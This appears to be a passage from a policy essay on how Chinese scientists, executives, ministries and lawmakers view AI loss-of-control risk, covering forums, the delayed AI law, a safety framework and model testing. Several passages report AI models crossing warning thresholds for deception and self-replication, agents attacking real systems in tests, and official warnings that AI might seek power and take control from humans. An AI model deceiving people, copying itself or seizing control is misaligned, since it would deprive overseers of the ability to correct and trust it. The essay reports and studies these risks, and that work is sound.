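All three work at Tsinghua. So does Xiao Qian, deputy director of its Center for International Security and Strategy, who argued in April 2025 for trust and cooperation with the United States to "address the existential risks of AI", according to MIRI. Part of what The Economist describes as a camp may therefore be one university's network. The network has influence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for how China governs the most advanced AI. But foreign visitors probably hear more about extinction at Tsinghua than at the planning commission.

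### The case for development first

Zhu Songchun, like Yao, compares AI to nuclear weapons. He advises the party and directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and a state-backed programme with the same aim. He has argued that AI is as important as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era drive to build nuclear weapons and the rockets to carry them. Yao's point is that both technologies could kill a great many people, while Zhu's is that a great power needs both and that the state should organise the work. These views are compatible, and Zhu has not ruled out in his reported remarks that AI might escape control.

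Zhu is also unhappy with where the money goes. Fu quotes him calling the AI field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". His institute is looking for a route to human-level AI other than the large language models that most companies build, so it would gain if the state took his advice.

Yin Hejun's views are the hardest in this group to determine. In 2024, when he was science minister, he wrote that development was China's greatest source of security, but The Economist points out that this was an old party slogan.

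The views of Gao Wen and Gong Ke are much easier to determine, because both recently answered most of the relevant questions in front of an audience. Gao lectured the Politburo at its first study session on AI, in 2018. Gong is a former president of Nankai University in Tianjin and runs the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies. They appeared together in Hong Kong in December 2026.

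### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum met on 2 December at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore as co-hosts. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had published new essays saying their companies had already slowed down. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model, the first big stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The company used the time to protect the model from theft, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei also wanted the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed "at a real competitive cost".

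Faisal and The Free Press Journal both take their accounts of the panel from a South China Morning Post report of 3 December, so their agreement does not independently confirm what was said. An editor in Hong Kong had also already chosen which remarks to print in that report.

Gao wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy. He argued against restrictions except on systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, but that exception could be very large. Most of a modern AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line instructions, and an AI agent with a broad task often picks intermediate goals that its users never specified. A strict reading of Gao's exception might cover most of the leading models, while a loose one might cover none of them until one had done some damage.

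Xue, who moderated, warned that the companies behind the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it, which is a problem for either reading. If he is right, a regulator can't apply Gao's rule by asking developers which of their systems are dangerous. It would have to test every advanced model before release and monitor it afterwards, or hold models back until their makers could show they were safe. The second option would be close to what Gao was arguing against.

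Gong said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He presumably meant Amodei and Altman, whose companies would benefit if rivals slowed down. His point about interests is fair, but it also applies to Gao in Hong Kong, who directs a laboratory that builds AI.

Gong's model for AI safety was civil aviation, where strict rules coexist with steady innovation, and he wanted to make it mandatory to report AI incidents. The comparison supports more restraint than his remarks about markets suggest. Regulators take years to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and they ground a whole fleet when they suspect a design fault. China's regulator was among the first to ground Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. If AI worked like aviation, a 60-day wait before deployment would look short. People in aviation can also learn from accidents,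 because a crash is terrible but limited and investigators can examine the wreckage. If an AI system escaped human control, people might not get the chance to investigate.

He added that AI is an engineering system built by humans and not an uncontrollable natural force. Humans do build AI, but they have also created many things they could not control, including computer worms and financial crises. The party theorist Wang Weiguang made much the same argument in *Marxist Philosophy*, inferring that humans can control AI because they make it.

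The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. The joint safety work they had in mind with the United States would run mainly through the dialogue on AI risks and the incident channel that the two governments announced after their September summit. Gong suggested that the two sides agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. His domestic proposal matters here too, because Beijing can't tell Washington about an incident that a Chinese company has kept to itself. Gao argued that cooperation would speed up AI progress, while conflict would hurt both countries.

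### Eight people and four questions

The table compares these eight people's statements on the four separate questions combined in the word "split". A dash means that the person didn't answer the question in the statements discussed here.

| | Is loss of control a real risk? | Should the state regulate for it now? | Should developers slow down? | Should China work with the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
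| Andrew Yao | Yes, and worse than nuclear weapons | Yes, in the 2024 joint article | – | Works with Western scientists |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes, in the 2024 joint article | – | Works with Western scientists |
| Xue Lan | Yes, and perhaps without warning | Yes, by monitoring models | No | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Yes, including extinction | – | – | – |
| Zhu Songchun | – | – | No, the state should push harder | – |
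| Yin Hejun | – | – | No, development brings security | – |
| Gao Wen | Yes, by implication | Yes, for systems that change their own goals | No | Yes, and it would speed up progress |
| Gong Ke | Doubtful, since people built AI | Yes, with mandatory incident reports | No, evidence and markets should decide | Yes |

The top and bottom halves of the table mostly don't contradict each other, so they give little support to The Economist's division into two camps. The clearest disagreement is between Zeng and Gong on the first question. Gao's and Xue's rows are nearly the same. Yao, Zhang and Zeng ask for safety, which is not the same as asking Chinese companies to slow down. The dashes in Zhu's and Yin's rows also matter, because The Economist called them accelerationists based only on what they said about speed.

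### The sceptics

Many Chinese critics of AI have different worries. Fu's study found such critics in universities, ministries, companies and the press. One complaint is about waste. Wang Yong of Peking University said that some local governments now think that "continuing to develop traditional industries is a sign of being outdated", and the party secretary of Guangxi, a province with little AI industry, declared that the province could not be absent from the field. China's leadership shares this complaint and may have started it. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

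Some also complain that AI doesn't yet do what its promoters claim. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, said that large models were still some way from serving as production tools. The computer scientist Mei Hong thinks that promoters generalise from isolated successes. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the repeated development of basic models an enormous waste of social resources, although Baidu already had such a model and would have benefited from having fewer competitors. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, compares AI to the computers of the 1980s, which the American economist Robert Solow said were widespread but didn't show up in the productivity statistics.

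Others worry that AI will be capable enough to put many people out of work. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences pointed to the industrial robots that have already displaced Chinese workers, and said technological progress had no "trickle down effect on employment". Huang Yiping, who heads Peking University's National School of Development, fears that workers may be unable to earn a stable income. At a forum in Shenzhen in January 2026, the economist Fan Gang predicted that technological advance would bring "a series of shocks" to the economy (Zhou, 2026, *Experts call for better governance to deal with AI risks*). People with these worries can't easily ally with those who call AI overhyped, because AI would cause mass unemployment only if it could do the jobs.

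Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, often talks to officials from the planning commission and the foreign and industry ministries. In *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay from September 2025, he compares America's pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's quest for immortality. He thinks AI may keep getting closer to godlike ability without ever reaching it, and that the dream of superintelligence mostly comforts American companies that are losing to Chinese ones elsewhere. He expects speculation in AI to reach hysteria between 2026 and 2030 and the bubble to burst after that, and he advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

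His view of society's future is nonetheless as bleak as the warnings about extinction. He thinks AI will destroy jobs rather than move people into new ones, because robots will build and repair other robots. Humanity would then divide into people who control AI and live long, healthy lives, and people who are controlled by AI and live in poverty and ignorance, inside an illusion designed for them. He fears that ordinary people will lose control of their own lives to whoever owns the machines.

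Yet Di wants China to go faster abroad. He recommends using state subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss if necessary, and calls this a land grab. Rebecca Arcesati, who wrote the introduction to the translation, notes that he seems less troubled by a possible AI bubble in China. On the four questions, Di would probably doubt the danger of runaway machines and reject a slowdown. He does want institutions that can adapt quickly, but he wants them in order to cope with inequality and unrest. Neither of The Economist's labels describes him. His contacts in the ministries are at least as useful as those of some professors who warn of extinction.

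### Company heads on AI that improves itself

The people who run China's AI companies talk more about their ambitions than about danger. Their goal is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's cloud conference in autumn 2025 that AGI "now appears inevitable". He said it would lead to a superintelligence capable of "self-iteration and continuous evolution", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Alibaba was the first established Chinese technology giant to use both terms openly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, but a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed him devoted to building AGI, according to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a series of interviews with a dozen specialists.

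Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.AI, has made the most specific commitment. In July 2026 he told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems reach their decisions, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the company spends the money. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the prospect of self-improving AI, which Tang presented to his staff as a goal.

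Some of these executives have access to the leadership. According to High Capacity, a newsletter by the analyst Kyle Chan, Premier Li Qiang's office invited Yan Junjie, the head of MiniMax, to a meeting with Li in early 2026, a few weeks after the company listed in Hong Kong. The invitation does not show that Li took Yan's advice, but it gave Yan a chance to make his case in person.

In the New York Times essay *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) observes that no founder of a Chinese AI company warns of extinction as Altman did in 2015. Chan thinks the founders' lack of alarm is genuine. The companies do work on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and slower progress, so they believe AI is still a long way from escaping its makers' control.

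At a press conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that American labs' much greater computing power might let them see risks that Chinese labs cannot. Chinese companies, he said, might therefore have to "speed up their pace" until they ran into the same dangers. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that China must balance development against risk.

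Xu's premise is reasonable. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab similarly told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society, which more computing power wouldn't fix. Xu's conclusion is much weaker, because approaching a danger to observe it only makes sense if you can still back away, and the worry about an intelligence explosion is that nobody could. Chinese companies can also learn about risks from other people's reports, as Yao apparently did, and Hu Naying's state institute has already seen models attack real systems in its own tests. Huawei sells AI chips, so it has an interest in faster Chinese development.

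Engineers at leading Chinese labs told the Wall Street Journal that they trailed American labs by months or more and that an existential threat looked distant. The first claim weakens the second if the gap is only months, because any danger that has already appeared in American models would then be only months away in Chinese ones.

### Human-level AI without superintelligence

Some specialists think the difference goes deeper, and that Chinese experts expect AI to become as capable as people without a sudden leap far beyond them. Qian makes this case in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. She finds that Chinese scientists increasingly see self-improvement as a promising way to reach AGI, but mostly expect human-level intelligence to develop through contact with the physical world. Robots learn by handling real objects, which takes longer than software rewriting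 other software, so progress that depends on them should be slower and easier for people to follow. Qian connects the difference to each country's resources, since China is strong in manufacturing but short of chips, while America is well supplied with chips but weaker in manufacturing.

If she is right, Chinese advisers could sincerely want AGI and think American warnings are exaggerated. It would also explain why Beijing finds it easy to plan for powerful AI and regulate it at the same time.

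But there are too many exceptions to call this a national view. Wu said plainly that AI would surpass human level, and Zeng's whole argument is about superintelligence. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a paper by a Chinese scientist who expected AI to improve itself recursively. He hoped the resulting "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Thompson also reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without people.

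Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think-tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. He says the companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. This could work well for methods that American labs publish, but it leaves China dependent on those labs for any they keep secret. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that China's political leaders judge each new piece of evidence without assuming that AGI is near, whereas Americans interpret every incident on that assumption.

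The specialists disagree less than they seem to, since Sheehan was talking about politicians and Chorzempa about companies. Most of the evidence also fits Chan's simpler account, that the companies expect the same thing as the Americans but later. A belief that AI will not surpass human level should not be very reassuring, because thousands of copies of a system as capable as a good programmer, all working without sleep, could be hard to stop.

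### Censorship, audience and selection

Chinese censors selectively remove pessimism about AI. They have taken down posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, according to *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a March 2026 New York Times article published in The Star. Yet Yao and Zeng can talk publicly about the end of humanity. One possible reason is that a crash embarrasses a particular company and the officials who licensed its cars, while no one can yet be blamed for extinction. If so, the public record probably understates how much Chinese people worry about AI products already in use.

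Political pressure also makes the apparent agreement against slowing down weaker evidence of what the speakers believe. By December 2026 the foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering, so a Chinese adviser in Hong Kong who privately agreed with him would have had good reason to talk about aviation instead. Gao's and Gong's requests for restrictions and compulsory reports are better evidence of their views, because nothing in the ministry's answer required them to ask.

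Speakers also adjust to their listeners. Wu was addressing customers who might buy computing power from him, and Liang was talking to investors. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, whose author has taken part in many dialogues among Chinese, American and European experts, describes official Chinese statements as more cautious about AGI than the American debate. Comparing what people say at home and abroad is a useful check. Fu found Yao's and Zeng's warnings on Chinese-language websites, so the two aren't simply telling foreigners what they want to hear.

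Reporters then choose whom to quote. In March 2026 the New York Times asked where China's AI doomers were. Three months later another foreign reporter published *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too* after attending a conference in Beijing with sessions on recursive self-improvement and humanoid robots. China didn't change that much in three months, but the first article was largely about consumers and film-makers, and the second was about researchers at a technical conference. Chinese state media also choose whom to quote, as with the experts in Qi's Global Times article. MIRI's collection gathers encouraging statements, as its title indicates, so it can show that such statements exist but not how common they are.

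Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and rank them. He knows the field well, but his organisation exists to bring the two sides together on AI safety, so the experts he meets are probably more worried than average.

### The missing survey

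Asking a representative sample the same question could correct for some of this. No one appears to have published a survey of Chinese officials, or of a clearly defined group of Chinese AI experts, about the risk of losing control of AI.

The closest thing in Fu's study is a March 2023 survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which most experts had a negative attitude towards developing large language models. Fu doesn't give the sample or the wording. The experts might have been worried about extinction or might have thought the models were a waste of money, as several of the sceptics do. Fu also notes that the survey came out before China's first AI chatbot and that some of the experts may since have changed their minds.

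Surveys of the public are much easier to find, and the Chinese public is optimistic about AI. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG found that 69 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Chinese experts may still worry about losing control of AI, since someone can think there is a small chance of catastrophe and still believe that the benefits are greater. Most respondents were probably thinking of the AI they use, which in China means free chatbots, driverless taxis and medical apps that shorten hospital queues.

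Some of the optimism also depends on trust in the state. Chinese parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government wouldn't allow a harmful model. Such parents may be optimistic because they assume that officials are worrying about AI for them. Only a survey of officials could show whether that assumption is right.

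## What ministries, lawmakers and funders did

Without a survey of officials, the rules they write and the research they fund give some indication of their priorities. Rules impose costs on companies and grants use money that others wanted, so both are stronger evidence than speeches. But different motives can lead to the same act. An official may order tests of an AI model because he fears it will go rogue, because he fears a leak, or because testing will bring his ministry a bigger budget.

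### The reported contest between ministries

In 2024 The Economist described a "turf war" between China's regulators over AI. It said the industry ministry had told researchers to test models for threats to humans. The science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development, and most security officials worried more about falling behind America. The magazine gave no source for these claims.

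Singer and Sheehan independently support part of this. They describe how the planning commission began to challenge the internet regulator's dominance over AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. The commission was the second of seven signatories to the final rules on generative AI in July 2023, behind the internet regulator. Signature order matters in Beijing because it helps determine budgets and careers. The commission also promoted a procedure for checking how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence, which gave it a way to object to other agencies' rules.

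In Singer and Sheehan's account, the planners did push for growth and compete with a regulator, but it was the internet regulator, which The Economist left out of its description of the turf war. They argued over how tightly to control what chatbots say. Singer and Sheehan don't describe ministries arguing over whether AI might escape human control.

The industry ministry is also hard to place in the cautious camp. Hu Naying's institute, which found leading models attacking real systems in its tests, belongs to the ministry. But the ministry's main job is to spread AI through Chinese factories, and its leaders met in June 2025 to plan this. Because the ministry both tests AI for dangers and promotes its use, journalists will find evidence for either camp, depending on which department they talk to.

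### The AI law on and off the agenda

The Economist's strongest example was the national AI law, which it said had been due in 2024 but had "quietly" fallen off the government's agenda because of these disagreements. Published documents differ slightly from this account.

The State Council's annual legislative plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists the AI law among bills still in preparation, with no ministry named to draft it and no deadline. A separate list has 17 bills that the State Council intended to send to the legislature that year, each with a ministry responsible for drafting.

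The AI law appeared again in the government's plan of 9 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024), only three months before The Economist reported that it had disappeared. The magazine may have been thinking of a separate plan, released a day earlier by the legislature, the National People's Congress, which included AI only as a topic for research. But NPC Observer (2024), a site that follows the legislature, notes that the legislature's leaders had given that plan preliminary approval in December 2023 and finalised it in April. The Economist's informants may also have known of an unpublished decision. On the public record, though, the government had never scheduled the law for 2024 and had not yet dropped it.

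The Economist's other evidence for a deadlock was a speech on 11 July 2024 in which the official responsible for the law warned against putting either safety or expediency first. The official was almost certainly Wang Hongyu, who ran the research office of the legislature's legal commission and spoke about the AI law at a conference in Beijing that day. His warning is weak evidence of a deadlock, because Chinese officials routinely say that development and security must go together, even when they agree with each other.

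The State Council dropped the named bill a year later. Geopolitechs (2025) translates Beijing law professor Zhang Linghan's commentary on the change. The table shows how the wording changed from one plan to the next. The text of the 2026 plan comes from the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

| State Council plan | Is a draft AI law listed? | General promise about AI legislation |
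|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yes, in preparation | – |
| 2024 | Yes, in preparation | – |
| 2025 | No | To advance legislation for AI's "sound development" |
| 2026 | No | To accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI's "healthy development" |

In 2026, officials repeatedly promised to speed up work on an AI law that was no longer in the State Council's legislative plan. In March the head of the legislature promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, also spoke of accelerating research, as Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported. By late May her deputy, Wu Zeng, spoke of accelerating the legislation itself, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude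 economy* (2026). But the State Council's plan that month listed 14 bills ready to submit and 28 more in preparation, and none of them was an AI law. The plan does allow for other projects assigned by the party's leadership, so an AI bill could still be introduced without having been listed.

The most detailed promise came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning commission. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quotes him as saying that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. He also said that AI developers and operators should disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. Wang promised companies regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try things out under relaxed rules, and Báo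 Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that they would also get transition periods to make compliance easier.

The next day, senior lawmakers reviewed the bills under consideration in the legislature's current session. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) mentions draft laws on Antarctic activities, water and cross-border corruption, as well as an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed. Lawmakers were considering this treaty although they did not yet have a national AI law before them.

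### Duller reasons for the delay

Zhang described the 2025 change as routine. She wrote that bills often go on and off these plans, and that some laws passed even though they had not been listed every year. She thought the broader wording let the government coordinate a general AI law with narrower ones on data, algorithms and particular uses. Zhang has a professional interest in the law's survival and was writing in an official newspaper, so she was unlikely to describe a fight between ministries even if she knew of one. Still, her point about the plans is easy to check. The law on pharmacists, which nobody has linked to a factional dispute, was in preparation in 2023 and still in preparation in 2026, as were a telecommunications law and a broadcasting law.

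China also tends to write narrow rules before broad ones. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* contrasts this "problem-driven" method with the European Union's single AI Act. China had rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, for deepfakes and generative AI in 2023, and for facial recognition in 2025. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan says the state often puts off sweeping legislation until a problem is highly visible and politically important. On this view, the delay was normal, and the pace picked up in 2026 because AI agents began breaking into real companies that year.

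With the general AI law still pending, lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to cover AI, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies, though it gives regulators a legal basis for writing some. In March 2026, AI safety also entered a Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Both steps required little of anyone, but they make it easier to adopt more demanding measures later.

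Disagreement between ministries could still have contributed, because a general law has to specify which agency is in charge, while a narrow rule can leave that out. But ministries could fight hard over who is in charge even if they agreed on how dangerous AI is.

### What regulators have punished

The rules China enforces mostly concern content and personal data. In June 2025 the internet regulator's Shanghai office announced penalties against several generative AI services, the first publicly disclosed case of its kind according to Geopolitechs. One website had cloned a user's voice without permission. Others had let users make pornography, fake pictures of public figures or guides to exposing people's private information. Some had skipped a compulsory security assessment, and three had gone back online without approval after the regulator told them to stop.

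These are real harms, and the regulator was willing to shut services down over them. Its routine checks have a similar focus. Singer and Sheehan report that its specialised teams audit how well models handle politically sensitive questions. The number of generative AI services registered with it rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, so the system was not holding back many products. A developer in China can expect trouble if its chatbot discusses Tiananmen, but it is much less clear what would happen if its model tried to copy itself to another server.

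The state responded more quickly and strictly to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent nicknamed "Lobster". The agent can read files, send messages and run programs on a user's computer, and it became very popular in China in early 2026. In March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. Around the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to people who built businesses on it.

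The two policies make sense together, though the contrast looks like a split. An agent with access to a bank's files could leak them or let a hacker in, while a start-up in Shenzhen has fewer secrets and might create jobs. The restrictions limited where people could use the agent, not how capable such agents could become. They show that Beijing can act within weeks when an AI product threatens something it already knows how to protect, but leave open how it would act if the agent itself were the adversary.

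Beijing's support for open models suggests that it does not regard that danger as close. Anyone can download the numbers that make an open-weight model work, and the company that released them can't take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous. A government that expected to lose control of its next generation of models would probably not want copies of them all over the world. Wang said in November that China would keep encouraging open AI development until 2030. Roughly 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face are now built on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Kendra Schaefer thinks it would take a major security incident to change Beijing's mind.

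### The framework that names loss of control

In September 2024 a national standards committee associated with the internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework, the clearest official list of AI dangers. The Economist's account would lead readers to expect such a list to come from elsewhere. Most of the framework concerned familiar problems such as biased data, leaks and illegal content, but it also warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

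A second edition followed in September 2025. It made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and sorted risks into those that arise inside the technology, those that come from its use, and those that follow from its use in society. Xi used the same Chinese words for the first and last of these, 内生 and 衍生, in Shanghai ten months later. His speechwriters may have borrowed them from the regulators' categories. If so, Xi's use of them is weaker evidence that he had been thinking about how models are designed, though it suggests that the specialists' work was reaching him. The September 2026 edition added the possibility of self-improving systems.

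The framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore its pages on loss of control without breaking the law. That could change. After the 2023 rules on generative AI, the same committee wrote detailed technical requirements that showed companies how to comply, including how to handle banned content. It could write similar requirements for dangerous capabilities. So far, though, the framework is closer to a statement than to conduct that requires a sacrifice.

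An agency that had spent years on censorship endorsed warnings similar to Andrew Yao's. This doesn't fit easily with the idea of two camps, in which security officials supposedly wanted speed. Scientists may have persuaded the regulator, or it may have wanted to claim a new area of risk before another ministry did. Both could be true, and a bureaucracy competing to take charge of a risk will at least pay attention to it.

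### An institute without a ministry

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test the most advanced models, and foreign scientists urged China to do the same. In August 2024 Matt Sheehan expected China to set one up, but said nobody knew which department would be in charge. Singer and Sheehan found no clear sign of such a body for months after the July 2024 plenum.

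The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association links existing organisations, whereas the British and American institutes were offices inside government departments. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Hu's institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Several of the scientists who warn about AI, including Yao and Xue Lan, have been closely involved.

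Singer and Sheehan consider the association's claim to strong government support credible, but they don't say which ministries provide it. There are some clues in the membership, which includes an institute of the industry ministry and Shanghai AI Laboratory, backed by a city government that wants Shanghai to be a centre of the AI industry. The association also hoped to speak for China at a foreign summit, which would have required the foreign ministry's consent, or at least its tolerance.

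The association's form does not suggest that either camp won. The scientists gained official recognition and a way to deal with foreign institutes as equals, but not a regulator, since the association cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. No ministry had to give up authority to another. If the leadership had wanted a strong domestic watchdog, it would probably have created an agency with its own powers, like the internet regulator. But it would have had little reason to let the association use China's name if it had thought the worry about safety was foolish. The word "Development" in the title also reassures people who suspect that "safety" really means slowing down.

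Britain's institute also lacked formal power and depended on companies' cooperation, but it still did influential work. The main difference is money and staff, since a government institute can hire its own engineers while a network relies on what its members choose to spend.

### Research money and tests for extreme risks

The Economist reported in 2024 that a state science funder had started offering grants for research on aligning AI with human values. This was presumably the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main funder of basic research. The magazine gave no amounts, so the report shows only that the subject had become respectable. It is also unclear whose values the researchers had in mind. A Chinese official could support this research because a method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions can keep it from deceiving them, or because the same method can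 keep it from criticising the party.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are better evidence because they covered risks that are harder to confuse with censorship. In July 2025 the laboratory published results for leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. For each area, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some models built for step-by-step reasoning crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.

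Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the laboratory's results similar to his own company's. Singer takes the work as a sign that China, too, now sees a need to deal with the most serious dangers. This is persuasive as a claim about researchers. Agreement between a Chinese state-backed laboratory and an American company makes it harder for either country to dismiss the findings as the other's propaganda. But researchers in both countries read each other's papers and use similar tests, so the results are not fully independent.

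Chinese companies also made safety commitments, which required little of them. Singer and Sheehan report that 16 firms did so around the time DeepSeek released R1, and that the commitments closely resembled those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024. Neither the laboratory's tests nor the companies' commitments establish what the government should do when a model crosses a red line.

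### The law as a test of the cycle

Singer and Sheehan's cycle explains most of this history without dividing the elite into camps. China's leaders tighten control when they feel strong, as they did from 2020 to late 2022, and loosen it when they feel weak, as they did in the two years after ChatGPT. Before the crackdown, Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI had risen from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The later weakness was political and economic as well as technological, with street protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 and youth unemployment above 21 percent the following June. Since early 2025, DeepSeek has restored the leaders' confidence, while the economy has stayed weak.

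The account offers a good explanation of changes in who leads and how strict the rules are. It also explains some government actions after DeepSeek's success that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Local officials began screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders, and some employees reportedly had to surrender their passports. The government was treating DeepSeek as a strategic asset that foreigners might steal.

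The AI law fits the cycle less well, because its timing was roughly the opposite of what the cycle would predict. Singer and Sheehan trace the idea to the confident years before ChatGPT and say that China delayed the law in the weaker period that followed. But the State Council first listed the bill in 2023, when the leaders were supposedly loosening control, and stopped listing it by name in 2025, a few months after DeepSeek had restored their confidence.

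Two defences of the theory are plausible. A bill takes years to prepare, so the 2023 listing may reflect plans from the confident period. The economy was also still weak in 2025, which may have mattered more to the leaders than DeepSeek did. But the second defence makes the theory hard to test. When confidence and the economy would push policy in opposite directions, the theory can explain either a tighter or a looser policy after the event.

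By November 2026 the economic planners were promising a comprehensive AI law with safety standards and compulsory disclosure, which is hard to square with the two-camp account that puts them on the side of speed. Their spokesman had said in July that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). He also repeated Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Given the sandboxes and transition periods, the planners have probably found a version of the law that they like, though they may instead have lost an argument and been told to carry out the winner's policy. The official wording, "legislation for the healthy development of AI", supports the first explanation because it could cover cheap computing power and access to data as well as safety.

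Such a bargain would be consistent with an earlier dispute between ministries, so The Economist may have been right that they disagreed. But the sequence would look the same without a dispute over existential risk if officials simply prepared narrow rules first, waited for visible problems, and then settled on a law that offers companies something. The government has not published a draft. When it does, the most informative clause will be the one that says who, if anyone, may stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

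## Private meetings outside government

Chinese and American specialists were discussing AI accidents in private years before the planning commission promised that AI developers would have to disclose them. Some of these conversations began around 2018, six years before the two governments held their first official talks on AI. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen unofficial meetings since 2023. The Economist's claim that Americans and Chinese had been talking quietly is therefore easier to confirm than its claim that China's elite is split.

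None of these meetings was a negotiation between governments, though officials in some capitals knew about some of them, and a few participants briefed officials before or afterwards. Most of what outsiders know comes from the participants, who put time into the talks and generally want them to continue. Their accounts are a good guide to what the groups discussed and how they worked, but a much weaker one to whether the talks had any effect.

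### Kissinger in Beijing

Henry Kissinger, then 100, met Xi Jinping on 20 July 2023. A State Department spokesman said he had gone "under his own volition" (The Washington Times, 2023). But South China Morning Post's *Henry Kissinger's 'heart-to-heart' talks with Xi Jinping in China* reported that planning had begun months earlier, and quoted a source who said both sides expected him to tell Washington what he had learned about China's thinking.

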